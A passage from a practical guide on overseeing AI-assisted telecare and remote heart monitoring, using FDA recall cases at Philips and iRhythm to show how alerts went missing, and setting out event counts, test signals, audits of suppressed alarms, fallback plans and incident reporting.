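Families sometimes simplify the explanation. One relative in Riverbourne told a grandmother with dementia that the sensors were "alarms for the property" because the truth would have confused and upset her. This may have been kind, but it means her calm acceptance wasn't consent. A service should record who made the decision and why, and review it if she starts pulling the sensors off the wall.

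### Questions for a supplier

A commissioner who is choosing a telecare service with AI can put these questions to the supplier before signing:

1. How many genuine emergencies did your evaluation include, and how did you look for the ones your system missed? A good answer includes follow-up calls or ambulance and hospital records.
2. Whose homes and voices did you test it on? Ask for results for people over 80, people with dementia or hearing loss, and speakers with local accents.
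3. Which alarms can the AI close, delay or rank lower without an operator, and who can change that list?
4. If a resident falls at 3am without a pendant, how many minutes pass before the system raises an alarm, before a person phones and before someone reaches the door?
5. How many alarms does the average resident produce each week, and how many operators are on duty to answer them?
6. Who finds out when a battery runs down, the hub loses its connection or a sensor falls off the wall, and what must that person do?
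7. What does the operator see during a call? The screen should show the resident's usual routine, hearing, memory problems, medical conditions and access code.
8. Can a resident refuse the sensors or the AI agent and still have an alarm that a person answers? If so, does it cost more?
9. Who decides that a resident is suitable for the AI, and what triggers a new decision after a fall, a hospital stay or a diagnosis of dementia?
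10. Which body certified the alarm centre, and did its auditors examine the AI or only the call handling?

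## Checking that oversight works, and stopping the AI safely

A supplier may answer all of these questions well and still start losing patients' data a year later. At two American heart-monitoring companies, technicians were ready to review ECGs and warn the patients' doctors, but for years some of the most serious recordings reached the technicians late or not at all.

### Philips and the disabled analysis step

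Philips monitors outpatients with a wearable ECG sensor. Its software analyses the heart rhythms, and a cardiology technician reviews them and decides whether to notify the doctor who ordered the monitoring. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, from July 2022 to July 2024 the software failed to send technicians some of the events it had detected. These included atrial fibrillation, pauses, ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart that can be fatal) and heart block, in which electrical signals between the chambers fail. Some met the criteria for notifying the doctor.

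The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes the recall to a disabled step called "secondary analysis". It lists 41,282 customers but only one copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect all of them at once. The recall covers versions 6.5 to 7.4, which suggests that the fault persisted through several updates.

The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. These reports don't prove that a missed notification caused the harm, because people with arrhythmias sometimes die even when everyone responds in time, and the FDA doesn't describe the individual cases. The true number could also be higher, because a doctor who never learned of a patient's atrial fibrillation would have had no reason to connect a later stroke with the monitoring.

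The FDA lists the cause as "use error", though it can change this classification until the recall ends. Philips (2025) calls the fault a software configuration issue and says it found the problem itself and the service is working normally again. Both descriptions could be true if someone chose the wrong setting, but neither explains why nobody noticed for two years.

Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended. But Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* dates Philips's first alert to November. Philips offered to reprocess the old recordings, and each practice had to log in to a website and choose whether to include all, some or none of its patients. Philips left practices to inform patients, and it did not use its routine channels to notify doctors of urgent events found in the reprocessing.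 The FDA still listed the recall as open in April 2026.

### iRhythm and the transmission limit

iRhythm's Zio AT is a patch that patients wear for up to 14 days. It records the ECG continuously and sends suspected arrhythmias to the company through a wireless gateway. The patient then returns the patch, and iRhythm analyses the whole recording. The FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter, objects to a limit on these transmissions. The patch could send only 100 events that the patient triggered and 500 that it detected automatically. The labelling didn't tell doctors or patients about the limit. A small alert appeared on the doctor's report when a patch was close to it, with no explanation of what to do.

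A limit of 500 automatic events over 14 days allows about 36 a day. A patch that detects 100 a day reaches the limit on the fifth day, so the patients with the most arrhythmias, or the noisiest signals, lose their live monitoring first. They would have been unlikely to notice because, according to their manual, a working patch and gateway don't flash or make a noise.

FDA inspectors (2022) found 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were serious enough for a notification but that doctors didn't hear about during the wear period because of the limit. One patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. Another patient's doctor had asked for immediate notification but didn't hear about the fatal arrhythmia until eight days after it happened.

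The inspectors called the device a contributing factor in that death, but their observations are not a final FDA finding. The patient's heart had gone into ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes, so even a prompt notification might have come too late. An earlier warning would have had a better chance of helping the patient with 32 minutes of tachycardia. The FDA had cleared the device only for patients who don't need critical care, and criticised iRhythm for marketing it for "high-risk patients".

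Other recordings reached the company but not its reviewers. If a patient's registration was incomplete, sometimes because billing or insurance details were missing, the software held the ECG where nobody could read it. According to the FDA, iRhythm had known about this since 2017.

iRhythm replied that the transmission limit was a design limitation rather than a fault, and that it notified doctors when a patch approached the limit so that they could replace it. It also argued that Medicare billing rules required the registration details. The FDA found these replies inadequate. In September 2022 iRhythm began a recall to add both problems to the labelling, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022), a copy of the recall record.

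In October 2024 the FDA cleared design and labelling changes that iRhythm (2024) says were intended to address the warning letter. The FDA summary of this clearance reports no clinical testing and does not mention the transmission limit, so it is unclear whether the limit has changed. MedTech Dive reports that iRhythm's quality and regulatory staff grew from 20 to more than 100 in two years. In April 2026 the chief executive said the warning letter was still open but an independent review had found no material problems, according to MarketBeat's *iRhythm Technologies Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), an automatically written summary. The company was also cooperating with a civil inquiry by the US Department of Justice.

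### Counting events at every stage

Philips's technicians could have reviewed every event on their screens within minutes and still have missed events that the software didn't route to them. A service can find these missing events by counting events at every stage and explaining any difference between the counts. The figures below are for a hypothetical day.

| Stage | Events | Lost since the previous stage | Explanation |
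|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the devices | 1,000 | | |
| Received by the server | 990 | 10 | One patient was out of range |
| Analysed | 990 | 0 | |
| Sent to reviewers | 600 | 390 | The software classed 340 as noise; nobody can explain the other 50 |
| Opened by a reviewer | 600 | 0 | |
| Decision recorded | 598 | 2 | Still under review |

The reviewers' own figures for this day look excellent, but 50 events were lost before the reviewers could see them. The service should also count each type of event separately, because a large number of harmless extra beats can hide the loss of a few cases of heart block.

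If a device numbers its events, the server can detect missing ones. A jump from event 40 to event 47, for example, means that six are missing. Numbering wouldn't have exposed iRhythm's limit, because the patch sent nothing more of that type once it had reached the limit. But iRhythm had the full recording as soon as the patient returned the patch. By comparing every returned recording with the events sent during wear, it could have found the missing notifications without waiting for doctors to complain.

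The hospital or clinic often has only the finished reports, so it can't do this counting itself. Its contract with the supplier should require monthly counts for its own patients, including the number of recordings on hold and the reason for each.

### Sending a test signal through the whole chain

Counts show whether events move from one stage to the next, but not whether the right person responds to them. To check this, a service can create a test patient, feed a recording with a known arrhythmia into the monitoring chain as close to the sensor as possible, and measure the time until a nurse or doctor receives the call. The service could run an automated test every day that stops at the reviewer's screen, and a monthly test that includes the phone call, on a different shift each time.

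A single test may miss a fault that affects only some events. If the fault loses one event in 20 at random, sending one test event a day has a 95% chance of exposing it within about 60 days, and sending ten a day shortens that to about six days. The FDA record doesn't give the percentage of events that went astray at Philips. If the fault affects only certain rhythms, more tests of the same rhythm won't help, so the test recordings should cover every type of event that is supposed to reach a person.

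Tests also have to reproduce the conditions of real use. A new Zio AT patch would have passed a test with one event, and only a test that continued past 500 automatic events would have exposed its transmission limit. iRhythm made a similar mistake when it validated its manufacturing process. The company reused circuit boards from returned devices, but FDA inspectors found that it had tested only new boards. A reused board could still hold the previous patient's data, which could use up part of the next patient's transmission allowance.

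The software should treat the test patient like any other patient until the last step, where a safeguard stops a real ambulance from being sent. If test events skip the AI filter, for example, the test can succeed every day while the filter suppresses alerts about real emergencies.

### Missing data and unexpected silence

*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes how a heart intensive care unit lost its central monitoring twice on 18 January 2026, at about 11am and 1pm. Each time, the system neither displayed nor stored patients' data, and it gave no alarm. Staff discovered the loss at 4pm, when they tried to look at earlier recordings. The report identified no harm, but the missing data made it impossible to assess fully what had happened to the patients.

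This is a single incident in a hospital, but remote-monitoring nurses depend even more on an alarm for missing data because they can't walk to the bedside. Jabin recommends making such alarms clearly different from clinical ones and limiting their number, since they too can cause alarm fatigue. For instance, if one server failure cuts off 50 patients, the nurse should get one alarm listing all 50.

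An alarm for missing data is useful only if someone treats it as a possible danger to the patient. iRhythm's system automatically created tickets when a gateway had been out of contact for 4 or 24 hours. The company told the FDA that it didn't review these tickets as complaints because it didn't consider them a problem.

Sometimes the data arrive but the alarms stop. The earlier formula for the chance of another alarm during a review also gives the chance that no alarm arrives in a given period. For a service with 38 alarms a day, the chance of a two-hour silence starting at any given moment is 4%, which is too common to investigate each time. The chance of a five-hour silence is about 0.04%, so after five hours someone should send a test signal. In practice, alarms arrive in clusters and are rarer at night, so a service should use its own records to decide how long a silence should prompt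 a test at each time of day.

A lack of alarms means much less for a single patient. With 38 alarms a day among 50 patients, the average patient has a 5% chance of going four days without one. Doctors who have asked for immediate notification about a patient with frequent symptoms should still question a week without a call. They can ask the monitoring company when it last received data, how many events it has received and whether it is holding any back.

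The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Boston Scientific myLUX* (2024) describes another unnoticed loss of data. An iPhone app with 7,649 copies in use might not have been sending data from patients' implanted heart monitors. Boston Scientific phoned the clinicians first and then, with their permission, the patients. It helped some patients reconnect and gave most a separate transmitter. Phoning tens of thousands of practices would have been much harder for Philips, but it could have started with the patients whose unseen events met the criteria for urgent notification.

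### Auditing suppressed alarms

An alarm that the AI suppresses on purpose doesn't count as missing data, so a service needs a separate audit to find out whether any such alarms mattered. Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen suppressed alarms and find no important event. If the true share of important events is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still gives a chance of at least 5% is the 95% upper limit:

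p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 ÷ n

If reviewers check 300 suppressed alarms and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. The AI filter at the four Scottish hospitals suppressed 1,007 alarms, so even after such a result, up to eight of them could still have been important events. The figure is slightly below 1% of the total because the reviewers would already have read nearly a third of the alarms.

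Ruling out a rarer error takes a much larger sample. The table assumes two minutes per alarm and no important events in the sample.

| Error rate to rule out | Alarms to read | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

The service has to decide what error rate it can accept before it chooses the sample size. If it considers one missed event as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews, the acceptable rate is about 2%, and a sample of 150 with no missed events is enough to support that rate. For someone who keeps fainting, a missed pause might be as bad as 500 unnecessary reviews. The acceptable rate then falls to about 0.2%, and the required sample rises to 1,500. A single clinic may need to pool its results with other clinics that use the same version of the filter.

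If reviewers find one important event among 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. They should also find out why the AI suppressed that event and search for similar cases, since a clear pattern, such as pauses in patients with a weak signal, can be more useful than the percentage.

The calculation assumes that the alarms are independent and that reviewers recognise every important one. Because a few patients produced nearly all the alarms in Scotland, a simple random sample would consist mostly of their recordings. The audit should therefore include alarms from as many patients as possible and also report results per patient. If reviewers recognise only 80% of important events, finding none in 300 alarms is equivalent to finding none in 240 with perfect recognition, and the upper limit is 1.25%.

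Reviewers who know that the AI has dismissed an alarm may be inclined to agree with it. To reduce this bias, the service can mix dismissed alarms with alarms the AI passed to staff, hide the AI's decision, and have two clinicians read each recording separately. It can also search where errors are most likely, such as among alarms the AI classified with the lowest confidence or alarms from the week before a hospital admission. This search finds more errors per hour, but its results don't belong in the estimate of the overall error rate.

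### Measures of oversight and their traps

A service also has to measure how its staff respond to the alarms they see. Patients can still come to harm when the four most useful measures all look good.

| Measure | Trap | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Leaves out alarms that nobody opened | Time from reading to action, with unopened alarms counted as still waiting |
| Override rate | A low rate can mean accurate AI or reviewers who always agree | Reasons for each override, and the share of planted errors that reviewers correct |
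| Missed events | Counts only the ones that someone reported | A review of every admission, death and ambulance call, whether or not there was an alarm |
| Results by patient group | A few cases can make a group look safe or unsafe | Several months of data, with the number of events and a confidence interval |

Suppose staff open 90 of 100 alarms within ten minutes and leave the other ten until the next day. The median response time is under ten minutes, although ten patients waited overnight. The service should also report the slowest 5% of responses and review each of those cases. If managers set a target for opening alarms, nurses can meet it by opening each alarm and returning to it later, so response time should be measured until someone acts on the alarm.

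The override rate has no correct value, and a target would push staff either to agree with the AI or to disagree for show. A sudden change in the rate is more informative than the rate itself. If nurses used to change 8% of the AI's ratings and now change 2%, the software may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking. Planting a few cases with wrong ratings can help show whether nurses are still checking.

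When a patient is admitted to hospital unexpectedly, reviewers should look for the first step that failed. For example, out of 20 such admissions, staff might have responded in time in 12 and opened the alarm too late in four. In another three the software might have raised no alarm, and in the last the patient's scale might have been offline. Reporting only a total of eight missed events would hide that four require more staff and three require better software. Patients may also go to a hospital that doesn't share its records, so the service should ask them or their families about recent admissions.

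Breaking results down by patient group can reveal problems that the average hides. For example, oxygen sensors can read too high in people with darker skin, and a voice agent may understand some accents less well. But there are often few cases in each group. If a service catches 7 of 10 deteriorations in one group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so the true detection rate could be very poor or very good. The service should collect more data, and it can review those ten cases in the meantime.

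Each measure needs a limit and a named person to act when the service crosses it. At a later inspection of iRhythm, the FDA found that complaints about skin reactions to another of the company's patches had exceeded its own control limit, but that it had not changed its instructions for preparing the skin.

### Why switching off is not enough

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act calls for a way to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. For a metal-cutting machine, that may just mean stopping it, but when a patient monitor stops, the patient is still ill and may not know that nobody is watching. A safe state therefore means that a simpler method of monitoring takes over, and what this involves depends on which function stops.

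| Function that stops | What happens if staff only switch it off | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that suppresses alarms | Every alarm reaches the staff | More reviewers, with the most dangerous types first |
| Software that detects deterioration | No alarms appear and everyone looks well | Simple limits on readings, and calls to patients |
| Software that ranks patients | Urgent cases are scattered through the list | Sorting by simple limits and date of discharge |
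| Agent that messages patients | Patients wait for a message | Calls from nurses, and a notice about the change |
| Voice agent in an alarm centre | Calls may go unanswered | Direct connection to operators |

The fallback nearly always creates more work. In Alcove's pilot, the voice agent closed more than half of the calls, so operators would have had to answer more than twice as many if it had stopped. A centre that has cut its staff because of the agent may no longer be able to run without it, even if it has an emergency plan for doing so. Before reducing the rota, a centre should work out how it would staff the first night after a failure.

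For 50 heart failure patients at home, a fallback could work like this:

1. The shift lead turns on simple limits for weight, pulse, oxygen and blood pressure, which the clinical lead has approved in advance. If alarms rise from 38 to 158 a day, as in the earlier staffing example, this means about ten more hours of work.
2. The shift lead calls in extra nurses from a list agreed beforehand. If too few are available, the service stops enrolling patients and asks another service for help.
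3. Nurses phone the patients, starting with those who have an open alarm, a recent discharge or no reading that day. At ten minutes per call, all 50 take more than eight hours, so two nurses need over four hours for the calls alone.
4. Patients hear what has stopped, who is now checking their readings, and which symptoms mean that they should call an ambulance. A patient who can't manage without monitoring may have to go into hospital.
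5. The clinical lead tells the patients' doctors what failed, when it started and which patients it affected. Doctors need to know that an absence of alarms since then is not evidence that a patient was well.
6. Once the patients are safe, reviewers go back through the readings from the period of the fault, and phone the doctor about anything urgent.

The fallback must not depend on the equipment that has failed. If the simple limits run on the same server as the AI, one crash disables both. The service should keep a current list of patients, phone numbers, usual readings and medications somewhere else. If the devices can store readings during an outage, the service should make sure they do.

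Staff also have to practise. In the intensive care unit that Jabin describes, a trained user followed the restart instructions, but the command did nothing and the screen then froze. Only the IT department could restart the main computer. A drill at night or on a Sunday will show whether anyone from IT answers the phone and whether the nurses can find the list of patients.

### Who may order a stop

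Article 26 of the AI Act sets out when deployers must suspend a high-risk system, but it doesn't name the person who decides. If only a committee can do so, a fault that appears on Friday evening may continue until Monday. The people who notice the problem first therefore need the authority to stop the AI:

- Any nurse or operator can stop using the AI for one patient immediately.
- The shift lead can move a whole function to the fallback, at any hour, without asking the supplier.
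- The clinical lead, or a named deputy, reviews this decision within an hour and tells the management.
- The clinical lead and the person responsible for the technology must both agree before the AI restarts, and only after the test signals have arrived correctly.
- The supplier carries out a stop at once. Unless there is an immediate danger, it doesn't switch anything off itself without giving the service time to prepare.

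Stopping the AI should be easier than restarting it, because staff often have to decide whether to stop it before they know what caused the problem. But an unnecessary stop can harm patients, for example by quadrupling the number of alarms when only one nurse is on duty at night. Stopping only the function in doubt is usually safer. A filter that has hidden one type of arrhythmia, for instance, can often continue to sort the others.

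Written triggers for stopping the AI make it easier for a shift lead to act at 2am. They might include two failed test signals in a row, an unexplained gap in the counts of more than an hour, missing readings from one patient in ten, or a single confirmed emergency that the AI suppressed. These thresholds are untested examples. The service should also estimate the risk itself. The FDA found that a calculation error led iRhythm to rate the danger from incomplete registrations as low, when its own method should have produced a medium rating.

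### Updates, logs and incident reports

An update can invalidate what a service has learned about its software. In September 2019, iRhythm adjusted an algorithm in the Zio AT system without seeking a new clearance because it believed the change would not significantly affect clinical outcomes. The FDA disagreed because such a change can lead to missed or wrongly detected arrhythmias. It said the company should have validated the change with patient data.

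Contracts should require notice of every change of settings as well as every update, since Philips describes its fault as a configuration problem. Before a new version goes live, the service or supplier can run old recordings through it and examine every case where its output differs from the old version's. For the first week, staff can run extra test signals and compare the counts at each stage with those from before the change. They also need a way to return to the previous version. Security updates may be too urgent for a long trial, but staff can still run the test signals, which take only minutes.

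A useful log contains each reading and its time of arrival, the software version and settings, who changed a setting, the AI's output, any suppressed alarm, what the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer did and when. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose. The fault at Philips lasted 24 months, so a log that went back only six would have missed three-quarters of it. Keeping logs for several years raises privacy concerns, which the service can reduce by limiting who may open them and deleting details an investigation would not need.

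In the United States, a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 calendar days of receiving information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to the event. iRhythm learned of two deaths on 25 October 2021, but the FDA received the reports in September and December 2022, about 11 and 13 months later. The company later reviewed 999,328 complaints and submitted 13 reports as a result. The FDA identified two more complaints that the company should have reported. EU device law sets shorter limits, generally 15 days for serious incidents and 10 for a death.

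These deadlines apply to manufacturers, who often depend on a hospital or alarm centre to tell them what happened. American hospitals must also report, within 10 working days, a death that a device may have caused. In the UK, staff can report problems with medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. A telecare product that isn't a medical device may fall outside all these schemes, so the contract should state who receives the report and how quickly the supplier must answer.

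Staff should report a problem without waiting for proof of its cause. A useful first report gives the times, the device, the software version, what the reviewer saw and what happened to the patient, and keeps these facts separate from any theory about the fault. Someone should save the logs and the device before the supplier resets either. The service should also decide who will tell the patient or the family, because after the fault at Philips that task fell to thousands of separate practices, and a patient whose practice didn't log in may never have heard about the fault.
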